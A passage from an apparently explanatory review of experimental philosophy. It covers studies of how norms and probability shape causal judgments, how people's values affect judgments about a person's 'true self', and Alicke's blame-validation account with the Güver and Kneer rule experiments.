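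Quillien compared the models' predictions with the average ratings. When Joe needed both balls, the best version of the correlation model correlated with the ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the best version of the necessity-sufficiency measure. When either ball was enough, the best versions did equally well, with correlations a little over 0.6. Ratings for the green ball fell as the blue ball became more likely, as the correlation model predicts, but this effect was weak and came mostly from cases where Joe was certain to draw blue.

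The experiments by Icard and colleagues provide another way to compare the two models. Suppose that P(B) is 0.9 and P(A) falls from 0.9 to 0.1. On the necessity-sufficiency measure, A's strength rises by only 0.08 when the outcome needs both factors, but falls by 0.80 when either is enough. On the correlation model, the rise is about 0.25 and the fall about 0.20. In the experiments, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by 2.24 points when both factors were needed and lowered it by 0.93 when either was enough. For unlikely events, the rise was 1.00 and the fall 0.78.

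The rise was therefore larger than the fall both times, but under the necessity-sufficiency formula the rise is no larger than the fall for any values of P(A) and P(B). This comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on the assumption that equal steps in causal strength produce equal steps in ratings. Icard and colleagues claim only to predict the direction of each effect.

Quillien and Lucas designed new experiments in which the two models predict effects in opposite directions. In the first, a player draws one ball from each of four boxes and needs at least three coloured balls to win. Two boxes each contain one coloured ball and nine black ones, and the other two each contain nine coloured balls and one black one. The player draws four coloured balls and wins.

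No single draw was necessary, since three would have been enough. Without necessity, the necessity-sufficiency measure is a factor's normality multiplied by its sufficiency, so it gives the likely draws a higher causal strength. The correlation model gives the unlikely draws a higher strength. Someone who gets a coloured ball from one of the mostly black boxes wins about 83% of the time, compared with 8% for someone who doesn't. For one of the mostly coloured boxes, the figures are 17% and 1%. The 37 participants also rated the unlikely draws higher, at 6.45 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.35 for the likely draws.

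The next experiment showed that people do not simply prefer unlikely causes. A player drew one ball from each of three boxes of twenty, which held 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. The player needed two coloured balls and drew three. In most rounds of such a game, the player draws a black ball from the first box and a coloured ball from the third, so the result depends on the second. Participants rated the draw from the second box highest, at 6.52, with the unlikely draw at 5.52 and the likely one at 5.12. The necessity-sufficiency measure had predicted that the likely draw would be rated highest.

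Another group saw the same game, but the player drew a black ball from the mostly coloured box and coloured balls from the other two. This time people rated the unlikely draw (7.65) above the draw from the half-and-half box (6.36). The odds and rules were the same, so what actually happened must also affect which alternatives people consider. The correlation model captures this shift only if *s* is well above zero.

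The necessity-sufficiency measure did better in an experiment where the player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball. It correlated at 0.98 with the average ratings, compared with 0.80 for the other measure. But there were only five averages, and the two measures fitted the individual ratings almost equally well.

The last experiment, with 357 participants, used a kind of pinball game. A flipper at the top sends a ball to the right, where a second flipper guides it into a bucket. A third flipper, on the left, never touches the ball. People were less inclined to say that the player won because of the top flipper if the left flipper was also pointing at a bucket, so that the ball would have gone in whichever way the top flipper sent it (4.95 compared with 7.11). Both models predict this. Ratings were also slightly lower if the left flipper usually pointed at a bucket (5.91) than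 if it usually pointed away (6.10), which only the correlation model predicts.

These results favour the correlation model, but they don't rule out the idea that people judge necessity and sufficiency. Quillien and Lucas tested one version of that idea, using formulas that Icard and colleagues had offered only as suggestions. Quillien and Lucas also chose *s* to fit three of their four experiments, though they used the same value for all three.

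Neither model is a complete theory of causation. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first, the correlation model still assigns Billy's throw some causal strength, because in other situations his rock would have broken the bottle. Quillien and Lucas reply that people first work out which events had any influence, and then compare their strengths. This seems reasonable, but it means the model needs another theory to identify those events.

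Simple experiments rarely distinguish between the two models, so researchers need to calculate both sets of predictions beforehand. The Concepts and Causality Lab publishes code for these calculations, and by October 2026 The Experimental Philosophy Blog had also announced a software package and an interactive app for models of causal judgment.

### Rescues, music boxes and mice

The double-prevention experiments described earlier also tested both models. Peter's push makes a difference only if Jack tries to catch the bottle, so if people rarely imagine Jack trying, both models predict a low rating for Peter. O'Neill and colleagues found that the correlation model fitted the ratings slightly better. Across the five stories in their second experiment, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average ratings, compared with 0.84 for the necessity-sufficiency model.

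These figures overstate the models' success, because O'Neill and colleagues had no independent measure of how normal each event was. They inferred the normality values from the same ratings the models were meant to explain, using at least as many adjustable values as there were average ratings.

Some of the inferred values are also odd. In the bottle story, the necessity-sufficiency model fits best if people imagine Peter's deliberate push of Jack more often (0.60) than Mike's accidental knock (0.40), and the correlation model gives the two nearly equal values (0.91 and 0.89). People should imagine the knock more readily than the push, because accidents like Mike's happen "all the time".

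Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, used a simpler task with no rules or people. A music box played when stars on top of it spun, and some stars spun more reliably than others. Participants watched each star four times to learn how reliably it spun. One kind of box played only when both stars spun, and the other played when at least one did. Adults then saw a result and chose which star explained it.

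In the first experiment, 78% of adults chose the less expected event when the result needed both, and 79% chose the more expected one when either was enough. In the second experiment, the figures were 67%, which was not clearly above chance, and 86%. So the reversal appears even when participants aren't told the probabilities and have nobody to blame.

In most of these experiments, the causes work by fixed rules. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues used causes that work only some of the time. They taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. Each student then made 56 judgments, including what would have happened if a particular mouse had lacked a hormone and how far one hormone was the reason for another.

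Rehder and colleagues proposed that people carry out the calculation by starting from what actually happened and moving away from it in a limited number of small random steps. This would explain why imagined alternatives stay close to reality without assuming that people have a fixed tendency to copy it. Their best model of this kind did about as well as the model with *s*, and one of the two gave the best fit for about 70% of the students.

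But none of the models predicted the full range of the students' answers. All of them used correlation to calculate causal strength, so the experiment does not show whether the necessity-sufficiency measure would have done better.

### How a rule can act like a probability

Researchers know the probability of each draw from a box of balls, but a rule doesn't specify a probability. It also isn't obvious why breaking a rule should affect causal judgments the same way improbability does.

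In an invented example, the professor and the assistant each take a pen on 90% of days. If P(A) were simply a forecast, both acts would have a causal strength of 0.91, and people would have no reason to single out the professor. If the rule lowers the professor's value to 0.3, his strength becomes 0.97 and the assistant's falls to 0.37, which is much closer to what people say. But 0.3 would be a terrible forecast. Assuming the two acts are independent, someone who relied on it would expect both people to take pens on 27% of days, when they actually do so on 81%.

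The theory therefore has to separate how readily people imagine an event from how likely they believe it is. This separation also applies outside morality. With *s* at 0.73, people imagine a one-in-ten draw about three-quarters of the time once it has happened, without believing that it was likely. The separation also fits the finding by Danks and colleagues that people can disapprove of Jones and still learn accurately what his liquid does to plants.

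Independent evidence suggests that norms affect what people imagine. Icard and colleagues cite studies in which participants who were asked how a story could have gone differently tended to mention both common possibilities and morally better ones. In another study, people rated a possibility as more relevant if it conformed to a norm.

Other influences on imagination have similar effects on causal judgment. People more readily imagine someone leaving out an action they took than adding one they didn't, and they more readily change recent events than earlier ones. They also tend to rate actions as more causal than omissions, and recent events as more causal than earlier ones. Quillien and Lucas report that both causal preferences reverse when either factor alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. The effect of rule-breaking reverses in the same way, which is good evidence that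 imagination plays a part in all three. It is weaker evidence that people actually imagine one situation after another, which Icard and colleagues did not test and Quillien and Lucas do not commit to.

Whether norms should guide imagination is a separate question from whether they do. Hitchcock and Knobe's rationale suggests they should, because imagining a professor who obeys the rule points to a change worth making, even if he is unlikely to make it. Quillien's rationale is that people look for causes that would produce the outcome in a wide range of likely circumstances. This explains why probability matters, but not why a rule should. A professor who has ignored repeated emails will probably go on taking pens, so a search for causes that carry over to future situations gives no reason to imagine him stopping. Quillien offers this justification only for statistical norms but suggests that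 others might extend it.

Researchers also lack a formula for combining the two kinds of norm. Icard and colleagues assume only that violating either kind makes an event less normal. The formula matters in the version of the pen story where professors always take pens against the rules, and assistants never do although they may. Suppose each act scores 0.9 on one kind of norm and 0.1 on the other. If people simply averaged the scores, both acts would have a normality of 0.5 and a strength of 0.75. But people tend to name the professor, so the rule must have counted for more than the frequency. If researchers can choose the weights after seeing the answers, however, they can explain many different results. For rules, the theory predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size.

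The main argument for combining the two is that they affect adults' causal judgments in the same ways, but children may be different. Ozdemir and Walker describe an earlier study by Jana Samland and colleagues in which a bear and a hedgehog take all the pens and only the hedgehog is breaking a rule. Five-year-olds, like adults, tended to say that the hedgehog caused the problem. But when Ozdemir and Walker gave children aged five to seven the music-box task, 61 of 64 chose the more expected event, whether or not the result needed both stars.

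The difference in how children respond to rules and to frequencies may come from the tasks, so it doesn't rule out that both feed into a single sense of normality from the start. In a third experiment, with billiard balls whose workings were easier to understand, children chose the unexpected cause more often when the result needed both causes. The five-year-olds who picked the hedgehog may have matched the animal that did something bad with the bad result, without imagining any alternatives.

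## The true self is seen as good by the judge's own standards

People who disagree about whether the professor caused the pen shortage can still agree that it depended on what he did. Judgments about what someone is really like have no such obvious basis in agreed facts, so it is harder to assess how values influence them.

In *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge is a miser for most of the story and generous by the end. Both are Scrooge, but *The True Self* observes that readers tend to think the generous man reveals his true nature. The self includes everything about a person, such as memories, tastes, moods and bad habits, while the true self is only the part that people think makes someone who they really are. An addict may want both to stay sober and to have another dose. Both desires belong to the self, but people tend to regard one as more authentic.

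People usually flatter themselves and are quick to blame other people's bad behaviour on their characters. Westerners also tend to see the self as more independent of social relationships than people from other cultures do. But judgments about the true self seem more uniform. People think of it as good and made up mainly of moral traits, whether it is their own or someone else's.

Philosophers since Aristotle have often identified the true self with a person's reflective side. Novelists and poets have tended to see it in the urges people feel before they reflect. On either view, one could tell whether a desire belonged to someone's true self by finding out where in the mind it came from, without asking whether it was good.

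### Changes for better and for worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better than in changes for the worse. In their first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed, such as a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. Participants said whether the change came from the person's true self, from the person's "surface self" (what they had learned from society or others) or from neither. They also rated how far the person was now being true to the deepest part of himself or herself.

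In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated this study and the next one with 803 Americans recruited online. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan in advance. Chambers confirms in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* (2025) that none of the data existed at that point. The table shows the results for the first study. The neutral changes were matters of taste, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs.

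| Type of change | Credited to the true self | Being true to oneself now (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| For the better | 68% | 6.81 |
| For the worse | 54% | 5.23 |
| Neutral | 37% | 5.74 |

The difference between types of change was clear but smaller than in the original study. It accounted for 20% of the variation in the first answer and 22% in the second, compared with 39% and 33% originally.

People also attributed bad changes to the true self more than half the time, and more often than they did neutral changes. The two questions may measure different things. The first is about what caused the change, and someone could think that a man's cruelty came from deep inside him but doubt that he is true to himself when he acts on it.

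On the first question, one of the eight moral stories showed the reverse pattern. When a boss changed for the worse, 59% credited the true self, compared with 44% when the boss changed for the better. A story about a romantic partner showed no clear difference. Ratings of being true to oneself were higher for the good change in all eight stories, though only slightly for the boss.

Some participants complained that they weren't told why anyone in the stories had changed, so they may have guessed at the causes. For example, 65% attributed the change to the true self when someone overcame alcoholism, but only 35% did when someone became an alcoholic. People may think of alcoholism as an illness that happens to a person, and of recovery as something a person has to want. If so, their answers reflect different beliefs about what caused the two changes, not only judgments about whether the changes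 were good.

Lee and Feldman think that social norms may play a part in what people see as the true self, but it looks like a small one. They asked how well each change fitted social norms and compared the answers with judgments about the true self. The correlations were close to zero for the choice between true and surface self, and 0.15 (good changes) and 0.09 (bad changes) for the ratings. They reached 0.21 in the second study, which is about 4% of the variation.

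### Liberals, conservatives and a man called Mark

The second study avoided mismatched stories by comparing how people with different values judged the same change. Some changes were in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious or from promiscuous to monogamous, and others were in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian. Participants rated how much each change came from something that had always been deep within the person.

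In Lee and Feldman's replication, the 414 liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 out of 9 and the conservative changes 4.89. The 218 conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. This interaction between politics and type of change accounted for 35% of the variation, compared with 4% among the 201 people in the original study. It isn't clear why the effect was so much larger. Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independents, so the remaining liberals and conservatives might have been more committed, but the result was almost the same (34%) when they placed everyone on a scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal.

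Liberals and conservatives disagreed mostly about the conservative changes. Average ratings for these rose from 4.34 among extreme liberals to 7.03 among extreme conservatives, while ratings for the liberal changes fell only from 6.22 to 5.54. This would be expected if values drive the answers, because many conservatives presumably also approve of some of the "liberal" changes, such as becoming generous and no longer vandalising abortion clinics.

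Newman and colleagues' third study described a man, Mark, whose beliefs conflict with his feelings. In one version, he is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In the other, he is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. In both, he teaches others techniques for resisting the feelings he has. Faraci and Shoemaker give the percentages for the two most relevant answers in *Good Selves, True Selves*.

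| Mark's conflict | Participants | Only his feelings are his true self | Both his feelings and his beliefs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes homosexuality is wrong, attracted to men | Liberals | 57% | 30% |
| | Conservatives | 26% | 42% |
| Believes homosexuality is acceptable, dislikes the thought of it | Liberals | 38% | 43% |
| | Conservatives | 68% | 20% |

Both political groups were more likely to treat Mark's beliefs as peripheral to his true self when they presumably disagreed with them. Few people would have left out his beliefs if they always sided with reflection, and the political differences would not have appeared if they always sided with feeling. Still, at least two-thirds of participants in every row, including the row for conservatives who read about his attraction to men, counted his feelings as part of his true self. Values mainly affected whether people also counted his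 beliefs.

### Values, happiness and weakness of will

If people assume that everyone has something good deep inside, that assumption could affect their answers to other questions about the mind. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, tested this with stories from earlier studies that were not about the true self. Using existing stories gave them less freedom to choose ones that suited their theory.

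Philosophers usually distinguish valuing something from wanting it. A tired parent may want to scream at her child without valuing it, and a common explanation is that on reflection she doesn't approve of screaming. In the first experiment, 54 students read about Jim, who sometimes acts on feelings that he wishes he didn't have. In one version he believes in racial equality but feels drawn towards discrimination, and in the other the reverse. He rejects the feeling in both, so on the philosophers' account he doesn't value what he feels drawn towards. With the scale arranged so that 9 means strong agreement, students gave an average of 5.59 to the statement that he values equality and 3.37 to the statement that he values discrimination. They also thought equality was closer to his true self (5.93) than discrimination (4.37). Their ratings of what he felt and believed hardly differed between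 the versions.

The second experiment, on happiness, extended the earlier comparison of a devoted mother with a woman chasing a celebrity lifestyle. It added stories such as one about a nurse who either helps or poisons patients. All of the characters feel good and are satisfied with their lives. The 161 participants agreed that the characters were happy even when their lives were bad, but less strongly than when their lives were good (an average of 5.21 out of 7, compared with 6.25). They were also more inclined to think that someone living a bad life feels very differently about it "deep down" (5.35, compared with 3.93 for a good life).

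The third was about weakness of will, which philosophers traditionally understand as acting against one's decision or judgment about what is best. John, a professional assassin, decides to look for a peaceful job, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills someone. In the other version, he decides to go on killing, but the next day he gives in to the feeling that it is wrong and looks for a peaceful job. He goes against his decision both times. The 139 participants, some of whom read a similar story about a robber, agreed much more that the character showed weakness of will when he did the bad thing (5.73 out of 9) than when he did the good thing (2.74).

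Newman and colleagues argue that beliefs about the true self explain all three asymmetries. Their main evidence comes from mediation analysis, which measures how much an effect shrinks after controlling for another judgment. If people deny that Jim values discrimination because they think it is foreign to his true self, the difference between the two versions should shrink once the analysis includes their ratings of his true self. It did in each experiment, and ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs did not have the same effect.

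But the effect of the story did not shrink very much. In the study of valuing, the standardised effect fell by about a third, from 0.50 to 0.34. In the study of weakness of will it fell from 0.66 to 0.60, and some of that drop came from a separate question about whether John had gone against his decision. Participants did not generally think he went against his true self in either version. The average ratings were 3.42 out of 9 when he killed and 2.67 when he didn't, a difference much too small to account for the gap in weakness of will.

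Mediation analysis also does little to show which judgment comes first. Newman and colleagues found that their happiness data fit a model in which moral judgments affect beliefs about the true self, which then affect happiness ratings, but not a model with the first two steps reversed. However, participants rated happiness before they saw the question about how the person feels deep down. Someone who had just hesitated to call the poisoner happy could easily justify this by saying that she must feel differently deep down. The two questions are also close in meaning, so we would expect their answers to be related.

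A final experiment avoided these problems by changing what people believed about the true self. Before reading one of the stories, 570 participants learned that John was either good or evil at the core of his being. Those told he was evil were more inclined to say that he was happy living a bad life, by about half a standard deviation. The differences for valuing (0.10) and weakness of will (0.16) were in the predicted direction but so small that they could easily be due to chance.

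The happiness result is useful evidence against a pragmatic account. If people withheld the word "happy" to show disapproval, they should have been at least as reluctant to apply it to an evil man. The result is weaker evidence that an assumption of inner goodness produces the original asymmetry. In the description, evil John has no compassion and has never felt remorse, and a man who feels no guilt about his bad life has less to be unhappy about. People could conclude this without assuming that most people are good deep down.

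### Self-flattery, misanthropes and other countries

In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, two commentators suggested something like the idea that people think well of the true self because they think well of themselves. The reply was that people also see goodness in the true selves of others, which vanity would not explain. Lee and Feldman's data support the reply but suggest that vanity also plays a part. On a scale from 0 to 100, their participants gave an average rating of 83 to the statement that their own true self is morally good and 72 to the same statement about the average person.

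The effect also appears in people with a low opinion of others. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues had participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, then complete a questionnaire that identified misanthropes, who agree, for example, that others will take advantage of you if you aren't careful. Misanthropes were more likely than others to predict that a reformed person would go back to behaving badly, but they gave much the same answers about the true self. The 39 most misanthropic people who answered the question about the true self gave an average of 5.92 out of 9 when someone had improved and 4.10 when someone had got worse.

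Misanthropes therefore don't seem to use the true self to predict what people will do. They can expect a man to relapse while still thinking his better behaviour was closer to who he really is.

De Freitas and colleagues also repeated the original study of changes in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. They chose the last three because people there tend to define themselves more through their relationships than Americans do, and participants' completions of sentences beginning "I am" confirmed this difference. In all four countries, people credited good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, and the size of the gap did not differ detectably between countries.

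The countries differed in how often people credited good changes to the true self. Americans did so for 63% of them, Russians for 54%, Singaporeans for 44% and Colombians for 42%. Even in Singapore and Colombia, people saw the true self in improvements more often than in declines. The researchers recruited all the participants outside the United States at universities, and they excluded 68 of the 170 in Singapore for failing an attention check. These results are good evidence that the asymmetry is not peculiar to Americans, but not that everyone has it. The side-effect effect also appeared in many countries before researchers found it reversed in Samoa and Vanuatu.

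One explanation is that people tend to believe many things have a hidden essence and to assume that this essence is good. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others. Participants tended to say that the good laws reflected the nation's true essence. People show similar tendencies with rock bands, universities and even scientific papers, though they have little reason to flatter anyone in these cases. Nobody has explained why people assume that essences are good.

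### When someone stops being the same person

Researchers can also study which traits people consider essential by asking how much someone would change if they lost a particular trait, without mentioning a true self. In 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people thought a change in moral traits, such as empathy, would alter someone more than a change in memory, personality, preferences or perception.

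In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) asked 103 Americans to imagine a pill that changes only one thing about a person, and to rate the result from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different).

| What the pill changes | Oneself | A stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong | 41% | 43% |
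| Controversial moral beliefs, such as whether abortion is wrong | 35% | 36% |
| Memories | 36% | 36% |
| Preferences, such as a favourite colour | 28% | 27% |

Widely shared moral beliefs ranked first, but their lead over memories was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They clearly mattered more than controversial moral beliefs, even though controversial beliefs better distinguish people from one another. Heiphetz and colleagues think this is because shared morality holds relationships together. Someone who decides that murder is acceptable will lose most of his friends, while someone who changes her mind about abortion may keep them. In two further studies, participants expected a bigger change in the person when they expected a bigger effect on relationships.

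Strohminger and Nichols also studied real changes by questioning the families of patients who had one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages moral capacities, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly damages movement. Families of patients with frontotemporal dementia saw the greatest change in who the patient was deep down. Even with the other diseases, whether families still saw the same person depended almost entirely on how well the patient's moral capacities had survived.

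The families knew the patients well and had watched them change, so their answers are not just reactions to a story with little detail. But their relationships with the patients were changing too, and their answers may partly reflect that. A finding that moral traits matter most also doesn't by itself show that people think the true self is *good*. Other studies address this more directly. *The True Self* reports that people think someone remains more nearly the same person after a moral improvement than after a moral decline.

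Most people treat morality as the most important part of someone's identity, but people who score high on psychopathy do not. This suggests that observers see in the true self whatever they themselves value, which for most people includes being good.

### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

Many philosophers think that people deserve blame or praise for an act only if it expresses their true self. Faraci and Shoemaker call this attributability theory. On the usual version, an act expresses the true self if it comes from and fits with what the person cares about or is committed to. It isn't supposed to matter whether the act is good or bad. Faraci and Shoemaker accept that judgments about the true self affect blame and praise, but they doubt that people generally assume the true self is good.

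The evidence comes from four stories about Tom, a white racist who sees a black man trip and fall. In two of the stories, Tom spits on the man. In the others, Tom would usually spit but this time goes against his beliefs and helps the man up. Tom grew up either in New Orleans, where he was taught to respect everyone, or on an isolated island where he was taught racism. The 307 participants used seven-point scales to rate how much blame or praise Tom deserved and how far the act expressed his true self.

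A racist upbringing reduced blame for Tom's spitting from 6.6 to 5.5, but it did not reduce praise for his helping (4.3 without it and 4.9 with it). Judgments of his true self statistically mediated this pattern in blame and praise. Participants saw the spitting as less expressive of Tom's true self if he had been brought up to be racist, but they did not see the helping as less expressive of it.

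People severely blamed the Tom from New Orleans, who was taught to respect everyone. If they simply assumed that everyone is good deep down, they should have excused him too. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt only when something outside the person's agency, such as a bad upbringing or overwhelming anger, offers a ready excuse. This Tom has no such excuse, and neither does the chairman who harms the environment.

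A defender of the good true self could reply that spitting on someone is much worse than helping him up is good, so people would react to it more strongly anyway. Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that this explains responses to the chairman, since harming the environment is not obviously worse than helping it is good. But people may judge the chairman's general attitudes without judging his true self. Newman and colleagues make this point about Sripada's deep-self account of intention. The study supporting that account asked how anti-environment the chairman was, not what he was like deep down.

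The Tom stories are also poorly matched. Tom acts on his beliefs when he spits, but he goes against both his beliefs and his habits when he helps. That conflict is a reason to see the helping as less expressive of who he is, whatever its moral value. Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge in a footnote that they lacked a story in which Tom rejects a racist upbringing and then helps out of conviction.

Some of the evidence that people see the true self as good nonetheless fits their proposal better. In another of Newman and colleagues' experiments, 327 participants read about good and bad acts, such as giving away a jacket or smashing a car window, that someone performed either deliberately or while overcome by emotion. They rated how much the act reflected the person's true self.

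| | Deliberate | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Good act | 7.18 | 7.14 |
| Bad act | 7.11 | 6.11 |

People thought that a deliberate bad act reflected the true self just as much as a good one. They rated only the impulsive bad act lower, and anger provides an excuse for that act. Similarly, Lee and Feldman found that people attributed most bad changes to the true self.

If people are giving Mark the benefit of the doubt, we still need to explain why liberals and conservatives excuse different sides of him. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that conservatives see his attraction to men as an unruly emotion, while liberals see his disapproval of homosexuality as a product of his upbringing. The story doesn't mention his upbringing, so liberals would have to supply this excuse themselves, and would do so only because they think the belief is wrong. On this account, too, the observer's values affect the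 answer by determining which part of Mark needs an excuse.

### Whether there is a fact to get right

The psychologist Carl Rogers believed that each person has a real self hidden behind a false front. *The True Self* concludes that this real self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. What counts as someone's true self depends on who is judging, and people keep believing in it even when all the available evidence about the person contradicts it.

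People's values and their reluctance to accept evidence also affect their beliefs about real things, such as where a defendant was at the time of a crime, so neither is enough by itself to show that there is no true self. The case against a true self depends on whether there is any comparable fact about it for observers to get wrong.

It is a fact that Mark is attracted to men and believes that this is wrong, and there is also a fact about whether he would change his mind after more thought. A philosopher could define the true self as what a person would endorse on reflection, or as what the person cares about most, and then Mark's true self wouldn't depend on the observer's politics. Attributability theorists do something like this. But the experiments suggest that neither definition matches how people use the notion, since the same person may side with reflection in one story and with feeling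 in another.

In 2011, Knobe discussed the real case of Mark Pierpont, a follower of the ex-gay movement, and argued that the ordinary understanding of the true self involves a judgment about which lives are worth living. A blog post, also called *The True Self*, quotes a reply by the writer Noah Millman, who thought that from Pierpont's own point of view the "real" him was the one in conflict, because both the desires and the repression came from him. This answer is neutral on homosexuality. Around four in ten liberals gave the equivalent answer about the humanist Mark, and around four in ten conservatives gave it about the evangelical Mark. But far fewer in each group gave it about the other Mark, whose beliefs they presumably rejected, so even the decision to count both sides as real seems to depend partly on values.

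Liberals and conservatives could therefore agree about everything Mark feels, believes and is likely to do, and still disagree about who he really is. It is hard to say what further observation of Mark would show that one side was wrong.

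## Error, ambiguity or ordinary meaning

If no further observation of Mark could show who he really is, it is hard to accuse either liberals or conservatives of getting him wrong. The accusation is easier to make about the chairman or the professor, because there are facts about what the chairman wanted and about what would have happened if the professor had left the pens alone. The argument that people are making a mistake goes like this:

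1. The fact that the question asks about is the same in both versions of the story.
2. The right answer depends only on that fact.
3. People answer the two versions differently.
4. Therefore, some of their answers are wrong.

The argument does not show which answers are wrong. In the German survey, nearly everyone called the chairman's harm intentional, but hardly anyone called his help intentional. Whether the right answer to both versions is "yes" or "no", nearly everyone who read one of them was wrong, so about half of all the participants misapplied an ordinary word to a simple story. People do sometimes make mistakes on that scale, for example about probability, but such a high error rate is a good reason to examine the argument's premises.

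Defenders of the bias account accept the whole argument. Hindriks and Sripada reject the first premise for intention, because they think people see a difference in the chairman's own reasons or values. On a pragmatic account, the premises may be true but the conclusion does not follow, because people are not using their answers to state conflicting beliefs about the same thing. Defenders of a competence account reject the second premise. If evaluation is part of what "intentionally" or "caused" means, the right answer can change with the value of the outcome even when everything else stays the same.

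### The wish to blame

The psychologist Mark Alicke developed the best-known version of the bias account. In most earlier theories, people first decide whether someone caused a harm, then whether he intended or foresaw it, and only then whether to blame him. Alicke objected in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000) that these theories describe how a rational person would assign blame and leave out much of the psychology.

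On Alicke's culpable control model, people judge how much control someone had over a harmful event by considering whether the person chose to act, how much the action contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the harm. At the same time, they react emotionally to the event and the people involved, often without being fully aware of it. They may be reacting to the evidence or to something that isn't evidence, such as a person's reputation or attractiveness. A negative reaction leads them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. They may exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence than usual, or look for information that supports the verdict they already prefer. Alicke calls this "blame validation", and on his model it leads people to overstate cause and intention because they want to blame someone.

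In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) had already tested part of this idea on 174 psychology students. They read about John, who is driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30 mile-per-hour zone when he hits another car and injures its driver. He is hurrying home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine before they see it. Each story also mentions one other thing that contributed to the accident. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". The table shows how many named John.

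| Other contributing factor | Hiding a present | Hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| A branch covering the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| The other driver ignoring a stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

Overall, 49% of the students named John as the primary cause when he was hiding a present, and 79% did when he was hiding cocaine. Their ratings of how far he was the cause differed much less (5.70 and 6.50 on a scale from 0 to 10). Having to name a single primary cause probably magnified the effect, because a student who thinks the speeding and the oil contributed about equally needs only a slight reason to choose one over the other.

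This looks like a clear case of bias because the vial at home cannot have affected how the car moved, but people may have used it to infer something relevant. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe replications by the philosopher Justin Sytsma in which participants also differed in how good a driver they took John to be, and bad driving can contribute to a crash. Someone who assumes that cocaine users drive badly may be wrong about them without misapplying the word "cause".

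In another of Alicke's experiments, 290 students read about Robert, who misses a concert after four mishaps that each delay him by the same amount. One is his own fault, such as being stopped for driving at 60 miles per hour in a 25 zone. The others are mostly bad luck, such as a police officer mistaking his car for a stolen one. Alicke reports that students cited the most blameworthy event as having the greatest causal impact. However, he measured this by asking them to list three ways events could have gone differently so that Robert made the concert. Hitchcock and Knobe would predict the same result even if the students had no wish to blame Robert, since they think people tend to imagine alternatives in which someone obeys the rules.

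In *Bad acts, blameworthy agents, and intentional actions*, Nadelhoffer (2006) applied Alicke's model to intention. On this view, people think the chairman deserves blame for harming the environment and call the harm intentional to justify blaming him. Nadelhoffer was especially concerned about juries. Serious crimes are usually immoral as well as illegal, so if an act's immorality makes it seem more intentional, jurors may be unable to judge the defendant's state of mind impartially.

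A wish to blame cannot explain the answers about the computer executive or the wires, or the stories in which breaking a rule lowered Billy's causal rating. The bias account may still be right about some cases, and the best evidence for this comes from cases involving rules unrelated to the harm.

### Green caps and sailors' knots

Breaking a relevant rule can change which cause people name. In a story from earlier work by Güver and Kneer, a cat startles a pedestrian, who steps in front of a man on rollerblades. People overwhelmingly say that the cat caused the collision, but if a rule prohibits rollerblading on the path, they overwhelmingly name the man. Almost every account can explain this, because breaking the rule put the man in the pedestrian's way.

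Güver and Kneer therefore tested rules that no account would treat as relevant. In their first experiment, Mark is smoking at a music festival when a stage technician launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and the fire injures several people. One version mentions no rule. In the others, Mark breaks a ban on smoking, a ban on going topless (he attends in his underwear), or a request that everyone wear a green cap to help the festival break a world record.

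Each participant read one version. Those who read that Mark had broken any of the three rules, even the one about caps, agreed more strongly that he caused the injuries than those who read about no rule. They also blamed him more, but were not detectably more inclined to think he had known about or wanted the injuries. The sample was fairly small, at 195 people, after the researchers excluded more than a third of those they had recruited.

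In the next experiment, 287 people read the version without a rule alongside one of the others, and answered the same questions about both. The smoking ban still made a clear difference, but the other two rules did not. More than 70% gave identical causal ratings with and without the dress code, and more than 80% did so with and without the request to wear caps.

The researchers then repeated both experiments with a new story, in which sparks from a construction worker's saw set fire to rubbish bags that Mark has left outside his building. Depending on the version, Mark breaks a rule against leaving things near entrances, a rule that bags must be blue, or a rule that residents must tie them with a sailor's knot. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each violation raised ratings of Mark as a cause.

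| Rule that Mark breaks | Festival: separate groups | Festival: side by side | Rubbish: separate groups | Rubbish: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
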